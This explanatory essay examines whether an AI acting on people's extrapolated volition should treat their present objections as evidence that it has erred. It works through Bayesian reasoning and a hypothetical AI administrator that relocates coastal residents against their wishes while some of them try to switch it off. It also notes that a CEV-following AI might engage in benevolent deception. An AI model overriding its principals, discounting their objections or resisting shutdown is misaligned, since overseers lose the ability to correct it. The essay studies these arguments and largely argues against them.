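# Treating present human objections as evidence that a value extrapolation has gone wrong

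## What is an extrapolated volition, and how can one be wrong?

An extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wish to be. Several proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI from doing harm, would have an advanced AI act on this volition instead of on what people say they want today. People are often misinformed or want conflicting things, and a very capable machine that carried out every request literally could hurt them badly. If people see what the AI is doing and try to stop it, the AI may have misjudged their extrapolated volition, or they may be making the kind of mistake that extrapolation is meant to correct. In the second case, they would have resisted even an AI that had worked out their volition perfectly.

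In this report, "the system" means any AI that acts on its estimate of what people would want under idealized conditions. An "objection" is anything living people do to halt or reverse what the system does, from marching in protest to pressing an off switch.

### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred wanted the diamond all along. A friend who knows where the diamond is but hands over box A and sees no problem has not really helped him.

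Even if the friend knows Fred's volition, which is that he "really" wants box B, the friend still has to decide how to act on it. He could advise Fred to switch, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred choose wrongly so that he chooses more carefully next time. Only some of these options leave the decision to Fred.

The basic idea is much older than coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace it from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Her desire is a poor guide to her good, so perhaps her good is whatever she would desire with full information. But a fully informed moviegoer would have no desire to look up the session times, because she would already know them, and the real moviegoer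 ought to look them up. The ideal advisor account avoids this problem by asking what an informed version of the person would recommend to the uninformed one. The philosophers mostly wanted to define what it is for something to be good for someone. On crazy88's reading, CEV is meant for something more modest, which is to let an AI find out what people value accurately enough to act on it.

CEV applies the idea to all of humanity at once. Yudkowsky asks what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they want to be, and had matured together. The AI would act where those wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI, uses "want*" for what a person would want under idealized conditions, which may differ from what they actually want. Nearly everyone would want*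 an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. It should not intervene in the choice of pizza toppings, because people would probably still disagree about them.

The word "coherent" in *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) restricts the AI to the parts of people's idealized wishes that agree. It doesn't assert that those wishes do agree, as Yudkowsky clarifies in a remark preserved in LessWrong's wiki entry on CEV. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Ruling out a future should also take less agreement than steering everyone into one. By the end of the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky already doubted whether rules like these belong in the AI's starting instructions. Arbital adds that CEV is a target for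 people who already trust their ability to align an AI with very complicated goals, and so a bad choice for anybody's first attempt.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Some extrapolations are more of a stretch than others. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures, which he himself calls ad hoc.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. She would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. She would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous. Box B is a short-distance case. Yudkowsky's example of medium distance is Fred, who decides to kill a man named Steve on the ground that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he had less of it he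 would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

Spread is unpredictability. For example, Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. When spread and muddle are too large, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, but never to guess.

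None of these measures can be observed directly. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody has a little display on the back of the neck that shows their volition. The system therefore needs an extrapolation procedure, a rule that turns facts about actual people into a claim about their idealized wishes. Calling a rule an extrapolation procedure doesn't make its claims accurate. For example, one could give that name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and infers his wishes from the waving leaves.

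In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes two steps. The AI first builds a model that predicts what a person will do, and a good model predicts that the woman drinks the bleach. The AI then replaces her beliefs about the glass with its own and runs the model again, and this time the result is water. Anyone can check the first prediction by watching her, but the second is about what she would do with beliefs she doesn't yet have. Here the distance is short, so the second prediction is also easy to check, since someone can simply tell her what is in the glass. At medium distance the same check could take years, and the teaching might itself shape the answer. At long distance there is no such check, because she couldn't follow the explanation. The difficulty remains even if extrapolated volition is what "right" means. The Alignment Forum's entry on *normative extrapolated volition*,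 which defends that view, grants that nobody can run the extrapolation itself. A capable AI could at best approximate it from a good model of someone's mind.

### The coastal towns

A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. A government puts an AI administrator in charge of several flood-prone coastal towns and tells it to do what the residents would want on reflection. After studying the sea, the towns and the people, the administrator concludes that on reflection the residents would want it to move them inland within ten years. Most of them say they want to stay, but it begins the move anyway, and a group of residents tries to switch it off.

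The administrator may misunderstand the people. Suppose it concludes from the small number of departures that families can't afford to leave, when they actually stay for the harbour and the graves. Even a flawless procedure that starts from this mistake will produce a volition that isn't theirs. Similarly, if Fred wanted box A for its own sake, because his mother carved it, then the friend who gives him box B has misjudged him. Better information about the people corrects this kind of error.

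The idealizing step can also be wrong, even if the picture of the person is accurate. The administrator might, for example, model each resident as she would be after watching a thousand hours of footage of drownings, and count whatever she then wants as her considered wish. The entry on *normative extrapolated volition* separates valid arguments from arguments that merely change minds. Its extreme example of the latter is a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the viewer's brain. Someone has to draw the line between the two kinds of argument, and a procedure that draws it in the wrong place will misuse even accurate data. The philosopher David Sobel, whose objections crazy88 reviews, pointed out that a person's informed self at one time of life may contradict her informed self at another, and that an idealized self used to a far better existence might judge the actual person better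 off dead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, with no clear answer as to which layer has authority. For example, a resident may want to stay this winter, want her children to be safe, and want to be someone who doesn't walk out on her neighbours.

Even if the administrator extrapolated every resident's wishes correctly, combining them could still go wrong. The administrator would have to decide whether to count the inland communities that will receive the newcomers, and children not yet born. A commenter on the Arbital page lists rival schemes (equal weight for everyone alive, weight by present influence, weight for the dead or for future generations) and finds none of them an obvious point of agreement. In a 2023 note on the same page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a danger in a bargaining model due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which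 delegates for different views negotiate and, if talks fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose every individual extrapolation is correct, 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent control of the whole future in exchange for a promise not to build the hell.

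The remaining error is to act on idealized wishes at all. Even if the administrator's estimate is exactly right, moving people because of it is still wrong. Yudkowsky accepts something like this between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to superhuman machines. Two recent papers go further. *Position* (2026), which would align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. It proposes fixed constraints, including honesty, that no extrapolated wish can override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint.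 If it doesn't, there may be no answer to what the residents would want. Yudkowsky allows for that, and asks that the attempt then "fail visibly and safely".

A false picture of the residents is usually a fault in carrying out the task, and the system can correct it by doing the task more diligently. A bad idealizing rule, a bad way of combining people's wishes, and a misplaced reliance on idealized wishes are specification errors, which are mistakes in what the system was told to pursue. Pursuing a bad specification more diligently may only make things worse.

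In the contrasting case, the administrator is right and the residents, like Fred insisting on box A, are mistaken, because they trust a sea wall that will fail. In fifteen years, settled inland, they would be glad they had moved, without anyone having tampered with their judgement. But on the day of the attempt, this case can look just like the others, with an administrator sure of its conclusion and a crowd trying to reach the switch.

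### Weighing the attempt

Probability theory can help us assess what the attempt shows. A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before some piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, illustrates both with a blood test for a disease that affects 2.5 per cent of the population. The test is wrong for 5 per cent of ill people and 5 per cent of healthy people. John, whose prior for having the disease is 0.025, tests positive. About 2.4 per cent of people are ill and test positive, while about 4.9 per cent are healthy and test positive, so his posterior is roughly 0.33 and he is still probably healthy.

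The likelihood ratio isolates what the test itself contributed. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true: for John, 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. John's odds of illness go from 1 to 39 up to 19 to 39, which is the same 33 per cent. For the towns, the calculation is

P(wrong | attempt) / P(right | attempt) = [P(attempt | wrong) / P(attempt | right)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)]

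where "wrong" and "right" describe the administrator's extrapolation. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however dramatic the attempt.

The formula doesn't supply the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that some theorists permit any starting probabilities that are consistent with one another, while others also require them to be unbiased. A resident and the administrator could therefore agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach very different final probabilities.

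To decide what to do, the administrator needs a utility function as well as probabilities. The function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Rescorla stresses that utility need not track happiness, since a person may prefer a fair outcome that leaves her less happy. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An administrator 95 per cent sure of its extrapolation might still do better to stop, if emptying the towns by mistake would be ruinous and a year's delay would do little harm. The off-switch game, a formal model of a machine deciding whether to let a person turn it off, also uses probabilities and utilities.

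The dispute over the towns is largely about the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Someone who sides with the residents will think that people know a good deal about their own lives and seldom fight hard against what they would welcome on reflection, so the attempt is much more probable if the administrator has gone wrong. A defender of the administrator will answer that it ascribed a medium-distance wish to the residents, not present agreement, and that people with homes and boats on the coast would be expected to resist leaving even if it was right. On that view the ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky leaned toward the second view in 2004 when asked about people who disagree with the CEV, though he allowed that the extrapolation might be wrong.

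"Wrong" also covers several hypotheses here, and the attempt need not support them equally. Whole towns might revolt if the administrator has misread how people feel about the coast, but the trouble might stay in one fishing quarter if it has only given that quarter too little weight. Some residents would not argue about ratios at all, because they hold that the towns are theirs and that their refusal binds the administrator whether or not it is evidence of anything.

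## Does an objection carry information if the system predicted it?

A protest that the administrator predicted is still evidence against its plan if the residents were more likely to object to a wrong plan than to a right one. A defender of the administrator may say that the protest gives it no reason to change its mind, because it knew the residents loved the coast and forecast both the marches and the attempt on the switch. The defender may be right, but the forecast alone doesn't show that.

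Suppose that before announcing the move, the administrator is 90 per cent sure the residents would want it on reflection. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will object if it is wrong. If they are also 75 per cent likely to object when it is right, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07, and

P(right | objection) = (0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.675 / 0.755 ≈ 0.89

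The administrator's confidence barely changes. But if the residents would object to a correct plan only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 16, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36 that the plan is correct. The administrator should then think it has probably made a mistake. Whether 36 per cent is low enough to stop depends on what is at stake in stopping and in continuing.

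| Chance of objection if the plan is right | Likelihood ratio | Overall chance of objection | Confidence after objection | Confidence after calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.84 | 93.5% | 91% | 69% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 1.07 | 75.5% | 89% | 92% |
| 5% | 16 | 12.5% | 36% | 98% |

The forecast, shown in the middle column, doesn't determine how far an objection lowers the administrator's confidence. Suppose a second administrator is only 50 per cent sure of its plan. It thinks the residents will certainly object if it is wrong and have an even chance of objecting if it is right. It therefore forecasts an objection with 75 per cent probability, almost the same as in the third row, but an objection lowers its confidence from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

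The defender does have a point, because the probability that the plan is wrong, given an objection, can't exceed the prior probability that it is wrong divided by the overall probability of an objection. For the administrator in the third row, that limit is 0.1 / 0.755, or about 13 per cent. So if a system is 90 per cent sure of its plan and expects an objection with 75 per cent probability, learning that people object can't lower its confidence below about 87 per cent. The argument then depends on whether those numbers were reasonable.

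Surprise alone isn't enough either. The administrator may never have imagined that the marchers would bring a brass band, but if they were equally unlikely to bring one whether the plan was right or wrong, the band tells it nothing about which is the case. (Something improbable on every hypothesis may instead be a sign that the list of hypotheses is too short.)

### If calm would have been reassuring

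The last two columns of the table constrain each other. Yudkowsky named the rule behind this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the average of the confidence someone might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the confidence they have now. For the administrator,

P(right) = P(right | objection) × P(objection) + P(right | calm) × P(calm)

In the bottom row this is 0.36 × 0.125 + 0.977 × 0.875 = 0.9. If calm would have raised the administrator's confidence, an objection has to lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. In that row, calm is likely and raises confidence by about 8 percentage points, while an objection is unlikely and lowers it by 54.

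Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. They also treated both fear and composure in prison as signs of guilt. Someone who watched a single trial would hear only one half of each argument, but Spee had seen enough trials to hear both.

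An administrator could reason in the same way, taking a march as a sign that residents are too attached to the coast to judge the danger, and silence as consent. But protest and silence can't both count in favour of the plan. The administrator could coherently hold that protest supports it, as in the top row, perhaps because people fight hardest against a danger they can't bear to think about. But then a quiet town should lower its confidence to 69 per cent, and I doubt many defenders of the plan would accept that. The administrator can guard against this by writing down both probabilities before it announces anything.

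The rule allows some predictable changes of mind. In the 75 per cent row, the administrator's confidence will probably slip by a fraction of a point, but this is balanced by a smaller chance that it will rise by nearly two. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), calls it a common misconception that the direction of an update should never be predictable. The rule does limit the size of predictable changes. Nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their probability for something will later double. If the administrator puts the chance of error at 10 per cent but thinks this estimate will more likely than not end up at 20 per cent or higher, it should already be more worried.

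### Counting a forecast once

The prediction of an objection can itself be evidence. Suppose the figures in the bottom row apply, and in March the administrator surveys the towns about how they will react when the move begins in June. The survey has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, whether or not the residents are going to object. If it predicts an objection, confidence in the plan should drop from 90 to 63 per cent before anyone objects, because the chance of that prediction was 74 per cent if the plan was wrong and only 14 per cent if it was right. If the residents do object in June, confidence should drop again, to 36 per cent. If they don't, it should rise to 98 per cent.

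With a perfect survey, the whole fall to 36 per cent would come in March, and the protest in June would change nothing. An administrator that applied the ratio of 16 again in June would count the same opposition twice and end up at 3.4 per cent.

The opposite mistake is never to count the objection. In March the administrator sets it aside because it is only a forecast, and when the objection comes in June, the administrator sets it aside again because it was no surprise. Carlsmith advises that if you know now what you will learn later, you can learn it now.

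Expecting protest should not always lower the administrator's confidence. It may expect protest because people tend to resist leaving their homes, whether or not the move would be good for them. It already took that tendency into account when it set the 75 per cent, and it has learned nothing new about these towns. But suppose it expects protest because it looked at the residents' savings and found that they could easily have afforded to leave years ago. That finding is more likely if the administrator has misread why they stay, so its confidence should fall as soon as it learns this.

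Philosophers of science have a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence. As Eells puts it, already known evidence seems unable to support newly invented theories. Glymour (1980) raised the problem in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* against the whole probabilistic account of evidence. If a scientist is already certain of some fact E, then P(E) = 1, and P(H | E) equals P(H) for any hypothesis H, so E can't support H. But astronomers had measured the slow drift of Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists still counted the drift as strong support for his theory.

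The administrator could face this problem too. Suppose it has known for years that the residents rejected a relocation grant, and has always attributed the vote to poverty. Then it thinks of a new hypothesis, that they stay for the harbour and the graves. The vote is clearly relevant to the new hypothesis, but updating on a fact the administrator is already certain of changes nothing. Garber replied to Glymour in 1983 that actual reasoners don't see all the consequences of their theories at once, so they can learn something new by discovering that a theory accounts for an old fact. Howson argued in 2017 that solutions like Garber's can't work, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already had an answer. One common approach is to ask how probable the vote would have been on each hypothesis, without assuming that it happened.

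A system that knows people well needs some method of this kind, or it would give the least weight to their oldest and most familiar objections. The method also explains why "the protest did not change our estimate" is such an uninformative report. After a perfect survey, it would be true both of an administrator that had already lowered its estimate to 36 per cent because of the residents' opposition and of one that had ignored the residents from the start.

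### What kind of protest?

So far we have considered only whether an objection occurs. Real objections also have details, and a system that was certain people would object could still be badly wrong about those details. The likelihood ratio for the whole event is the ratio for an objection occurring at all, multiplied by the ratio for its details given that it occurs.

In the 75 per cent row, the protest alone lowers confidence in the plan from 90 to 89 per cent. The administrator then reads the petition, expecting people to write about the cost of moving, but most write that they could afford to go and that their parents are buried on the hill. If such a petition had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the plan was wrong and a 5 per cent chance if it was right, it would be eight times as likely under a wrong plan. Confidence would then fall from 89 to 51 per cent, so the administrator should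 be close to undecided even though it predicted the protest correctly.

Who objects can matter just as much. The administrator might have expected trouble from the fishing families, then found that the first people at the switch were households it had already moved inland. Those households know what life there is like, and by the administrator's own account they should have been coming round. The timing of the anger could also differ from what it predicted. A peak when the removal vans arrive, followed by a decline, would fit the idea that people dislike upheaval much better than anger that grows every month after the move. And if the administrator predicted a few angry letters, it has to explain why people are risking prison.

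Whether an objection persists after explanation is a good test because it bears directly on distance. If the administrator thinks the wish to move is a short-distance one, it expects residents to agree once someone shows them the state of the sea wall. If they read and understand the engineering reports and still refuse, that prediction has failed. An administrator that ascribed a medium-distance wish never expected quick agreement, so a refusal after one evening's meeting is much weaker evidence against it. But it should say before the meeting which kind of wish it means, because relabelling the wish as medium-distance afterwards would make both agreement and refusal fit its claim, as in Spee's witch trial.

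Details can also favour the administrator. The residents might cite the false belief about the sea wall that it said they held, and drop the objection when an engineer corrects them. An odd detail does not always deserve a ratio far from 1, because any description becomes improbable if it is specific enough to include things like the spelling on the placards.

### Dissenters who never existed

If a system can predict people's objections to its plan, do they need to voice them? Philosophers have debated a version of this question about disagreement between epistemic peers, people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that actual disagreement need not be more troubling than some merely possible disagreement, because whether anybody dissents can depend on accidents.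 For example, a tyrant might have killed all the dissenters, and nobody would treat the resulting consensus as evidence.

Kelly's main example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that divides philosophers into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". He imagines a world with exactly the same arguments, in which everyone happens to have found the one-boxing arguments more convincing. A student there who has studied both sides should believe what she would believe in our divided world, because the arguments are the same. What matters is how good the dissenters' reasons are, and counting the dissenters as well may be double counting. Kelly compares an insurance company that charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If the company knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from her age. Similarly, someone who has all the evidence behind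 a belief may learn nothing more from the fact that another person holds it. Kelly doesn't regard this last argument as decisive.

This argument favors a system with an excellent model of the residents only if the system already has their evidence. Kelly accepts that when other people know something we don't, their belief can stand in for the evidence we lack. Residents know a great deal about their own lives that may be missing from any file, so their objections are often evidence of this sort. Kelly also thinks actual dissenters are useful in practice, even among peers, because people have blind spots and tend to give a view too little consideration until someone defends it. An AI may also have blind spots, which it can't list in advance.

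Barnett and Li's *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* addresses a problem the tyrant case raises for conciliationists, who hold that people should suspend judgement when they find that a peer disagrees. If would-be dissenters count in that case, conciliationists must explain why they don't count everywhere, since some equally capable person could have disagreed with almost any belief. Brandon Carey and Jonathan Matheson had proposed that possible disagreement matters when it is in some sense "nearby". Barnett and Li think ordinary statistics can determine when it matters, without any theory of which possibilities are near.

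They compare thinkers to coins biased towards the truth. Each coin in a warehouse has a proposition on one side and its denial on the other, and is more likely to land on the true side, so flipping many of them is a good way to find out which side is true. If a tyrant vaporises every coin that is about to land on the denial, an honest tally has to include the vaporised coins. But the mere possibility that an unflipped coin could land on the denial is no evidence about which side is true. The test is whether an opinion was selected in a way that made it more likely to be a dissenting one than an arbitrary peer's opinion would be.

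Actual disagreement can fail this test. Suppose a million people sit an exam, each with a 90 per cent success rate on questions of this type, and a teacher lists 100 who disagree with your answer to question 17. The list shouldn't make you doubt your answer, because she went looking for people who disagreed and could have found 100 even if you were right. You do have reason to doubt it if the person in the next seat disagrees, since nobody picked them for disagreeing.

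I find this more useful for the coastal case than the distinction between actual and possible. The administrator can compose an eloquent speech against any plan, so its ability to compose one against this plan is not evidence against it. Asking an accurate model of the residents what an ordinary resident would say is more like flipping the coins, and the answer should count as evidence at once. The crowd at the switch resembles the teacher's list to some extent, since the people who come are the people who object. If 200 people out of 40,000 turn up, the administrator has to ask how many would have come to oppose a good plan. It also has to check why a quiet street is quiet. If the police have turned back everyone who set out to protest, the quiet does not justify the 98 per cent that real calm would have.

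### Kripke's dogmatist

Someone who is sure enough of the plan may think none of this applies to them. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument for that attitude as a paradox in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading, so I can disregard all future evidence against anything I know. By this argument, an administrator that knew the residents would want the move could throw away every petition unread.

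The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example of how this reasoning can fail. A driver knows that her car is in the car park. When a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like hers being towed away, she concludes that his report is misleading. By the same reasoning, she dismisses the phone call from the towing company and then the empty space where she left the car.

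Harman replied that getting the evidence can change what I know. Before Doug speaks, I know that any report like his would be misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know where my car is, and so no longer know that he is wrong.

The same point applies to the administrator. In the bottom row of the table, the statement "either nobody will object or the plan is right" has a probability of 92 per cent in advance, largely because an objection is unlikely. If someone does object, the plan has only a 36 per cent chance of being right, so the 92 per cent figure does not justify ignoring the objection. Only a system that gave its plan a probability of exactly 1 would avoid this problem, and no observation could ever correct such a system.

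Kripke saw that Harman's reply leaves a gap. A dogmatist can act before the evidence arrives, while she still knows that it would be misleading, for example by avoiding everyone who disagrees with her. The administrator could likewise stop taking calls from the towns. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) reconstructs the reasoning with a suitcase. You pick it up and judge that it weighs between 12 and 18 kilograms. You could check whether it weighs more than 17.5. If it doesn't, you will still believe that it weighs less than 18, and if it does, you will have to give up that belief, which you now take to be true. So checking seems to have no benefit.

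The mistake, according to Salow, is to judge the loss of the belief by what you think now. Checking makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kilograms, and if it does, you have no business being sure that it weighs less than 18. Likewise, the calls from the towns would change the administrator's mind only if they contained strong evidence against the plan. Supposing that they do, there is a good chance that the plan is wrong, and the administrator would be better off knowing. (Salow also considers a principle on which the puzzle never starts, because nobody entitled to a belief can seriously expect to meet strong evidence against it.)

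Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, disputes the argument's first step. Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her it had been cancelled, she couldn't reasonably call this misleading. So she knows about the exam without being in a position to know that all contrary evidence would be misleading.

*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) defends the dogmatist, arguing that it isn't irrational to ignore all the evidence against something one actually knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions the physicist Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron and left many discordant oil-drop measurements out of his published data. On a charitable reading, he was removing data that didn't belong there. But even if knowledge does permit this, the administrator would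 have to know that its plan was right, and it can hardly claim to know that with 90 per cent confidence. The Stanford entry also cites a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that gathering evidence maximises expected value when doing so takes almost no resources.

Harman's reply works less well for weak evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whose argument Simpson sets out, points out that some contrary evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. The knower then still knows that the evidence is misleading, and seems free to ignore it. The drop from 90 to 89 per cent in the third row is about that small, and an administrator might well ignore it. But if twenty independent pieces of evidence each carried the same ratio of 1.07, the administrator's confidence should fall to about 71 per cent. If it dismissed each piece as too small to matter, its confidence would stay at 90 per cent.

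## Why might a system be right to discount an expected objection?

The best reason to discount an expected objection is that people would probably object even to a future they would later be glad of. Yudkowsky makes this case in his 2004 paper on CEV, where he considers whether the programmers should look at what their system will do before running it. They might be appalled by what they see and cancel it, so although looking seems prudent, he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

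### The visitor from 1800

Yudkowsky imagines how Americans of 1800 would react to the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law made every state treat black people as people, instead of letting each state's white voters decide. Abolitionists would welcome the end of slavery, but most would be repelled by marriages between black and white people and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this.

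The abolitionists were right about the greatest moral question in their country, so anyone in 1800 looking for a humane person to inspect the future might well have picked one. If that inspector could only accept or cancel the next two centuries as a whole, his disgust at mixed marriages might have led him to cancel them, leaving millions of people in slavery.

Yudkowsky concludes that something about any good future will horrify people alive today. He says this is guaranteed because things will get better. Perhaps people will have given up private property. They may think of caged chimpanzees, or even compulsory schooling, the way people now think of slavery.

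Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), which imagines Benjamin Franklin in the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but it would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky also tried the experiment on himself by inventing a fictional world and adding every arguably good idea that offended him, such as hiding scientific knowledge so that people could have the pleasure of discovering it. Eventually he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea. Cold Takes' *Visualizing Utopia* describes a similar pattern: utopias close to the present sound uninspiring, while radical ones sound both more perfect and more frightening. All of this evidence is speculative, though it is hard to believe that Franklin would feel at home today.

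### The argument in steps

A defender of a system that has met with protest could use the example like this:

1. People judge what they see by the values they have now.
2. Some of those values are mistaken, and people would drop them if they knew more and thought better.
3. A system that extrapolates correctly will sometimes act on the corrected values.
4. So people will probably object to some of what a correct system does.
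5. So an objection is no reason to think that the system has extrapolated wrongly.

The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth doesn't follow. They describe only what happens if the system is right, while the likelihood ratio also depends on what happens if it is wrong. The argument also needs the premise that people would be no more likely to object to a wrong system than to a right one. The visitor from 1800 doesn't support that premise, because he would also recoil from a year 2000 in which machines had turned the solar system into paperclips.

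In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky predicts loud objections to a wrong system when he criticises people who would give an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a list of ten principles leaves most of them out. Even if the AI followed all ten faithfully, he expects that humanity would scream wherever the AI violated something missing from the list. The screaming would be a symptom of specification error. He doesn't assert step 5 either, and says only that neither letting the programmers look nor forbidding it is a trivial matter.

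The word "guaranteed" is also too strong. If a correct extrapolation were certain to provoke horror, then calm would prove that the extrapolation was wrong. It seems nearly certain that somebody will hate something about the future, whether that future is good or bad, so the existence of an objection gives the system almost no evidence. The system has to consider what people object to and why. An abolitionist's disgust at mixed marriages rested partly on beliefs about race that someone could state and refute. A system that discounts an objection on these grounds should be able to name the mistake behind it, rather than just claim that people always resist improvement.

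Yudkowsky accepts a limit of this kind in *Eutopia is Scary*. He writes that most possible changes make the world worse, so very few discomforts come from things getting better. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs.

The visitor from 1800 also differs from the residents of the coastal towns. Franklin is shocked because he arrives without time to adapt, whereas the residents live through the move as it happens. Nobody is asking the visitor to live in 2000, so his veto would decide other people's lives, which is much of what makes it outrageous. The residents are objecting to what the administrator is doing to their own lives. A defender could answer that the move also affects children who aren't born yet, whose interests need protecting from people alive today. That may be so, but it is a separate argument about whose wishes count and needs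 its own defence.

### Did values improve?

The example works because nearly everyone now thinks the visitor's values were worse than ours. *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, challenges that confidence. If people measure progress by how close past values were to their own, they will see progress even if values have drifted at random. Similarly, someone who wanders aimlessly across a field and looks back will find that the path generally led towards where he is standing.

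Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people are likely to agree about what is good, offers three explanations for the spread of liberal values that don't involve anyone becoming wiser. The values may have spread because of which countries happened to industrialise first and win the big wars. Liberal societies may do better economically in an industrial age, which would be little guide to an age when human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war. Some practices have also got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that communist and fascist regimes used slave labour on an unheard-of scale in the century after most of the world had abolished slavery and serfdom.

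A visitor from 1800 might be horrified by both a shed full of chickens and a mixed marriage. Many people today would say that he was wrong about the marriage and right about the chickens. A rule that ignored him on the grounds that values improve over time would dismiss both reactions.

Yudkowsky can defend the definition of CEV against the charge that history is a random walk, because CEV isn't a forecast of what later generations will believe. Arbital explicitly rejects asking an AI what civilisation would think in a thousand years, partly because people might by then have accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss while altering their own brains. CEV counts only some kinds of change as improvement, such as change that comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. But this distinction also makes history a poor guide to how far reflection alone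 would change people's values, and so to how much protest a correct system should expect.

Using moral progress to discount protest has a further problem. Forethought credits much of the progress against discrimination and subjugation to the arguments, protests, strikes and movements of the groups who suffered from them. A system that dismissed their complaints as the predictable reaction of people attached to old ways would have ignored one of the causes of the progress it was appealing to.

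### Arguing with your own volition

When Philip Sutton asked "What if someone disagrees with the CEV?", Yudkowsky first suggested that silence might be an appropriate response. In his view, a person who argues with her own extrapolated volition is resisting the conclusion her own thinking would have reached and inventing reasons against a good answer, which he calls silly and dangerous.

This assumes that the system has found her volition, which is what is in dispute. The rest of his answer is more careful. He says that if he disagreed with something the CEV did, there might be reasons he hadn't noticed, or his own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's on that point. He might also be someone who would find fault with anything. Or the extrapolation might have turned out wrong, or a different starting procedure might have given a different result. He adds that a CEV has no moral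 authority and that he would have no obligation to move his opinions towards it. He thinks people need to make their own decisions so that they can one day grow up and vote.

This allows the dissenter to keep thinking that the administrator is wrong, but it doesn't establish how the system should respond to her, and the administrator could still keep moving her inland.

Yudkowsky also guesses that a CEV would harm people if it argued with them, or even showed them its reasoning, because they would come to rely on it instead of working out their own philosophies. That worry is reasonable, but if the administrator won't show the residents its reasoning, it can't find out whether their objections would survive an explanation, and the residents can't point to the step where it misunderstood them.

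### Who gets to say no?

Several passages in the 2004 paper also seem to favour the objectors, but in most of them the "no" doesn't come from a living person resisting a running system.

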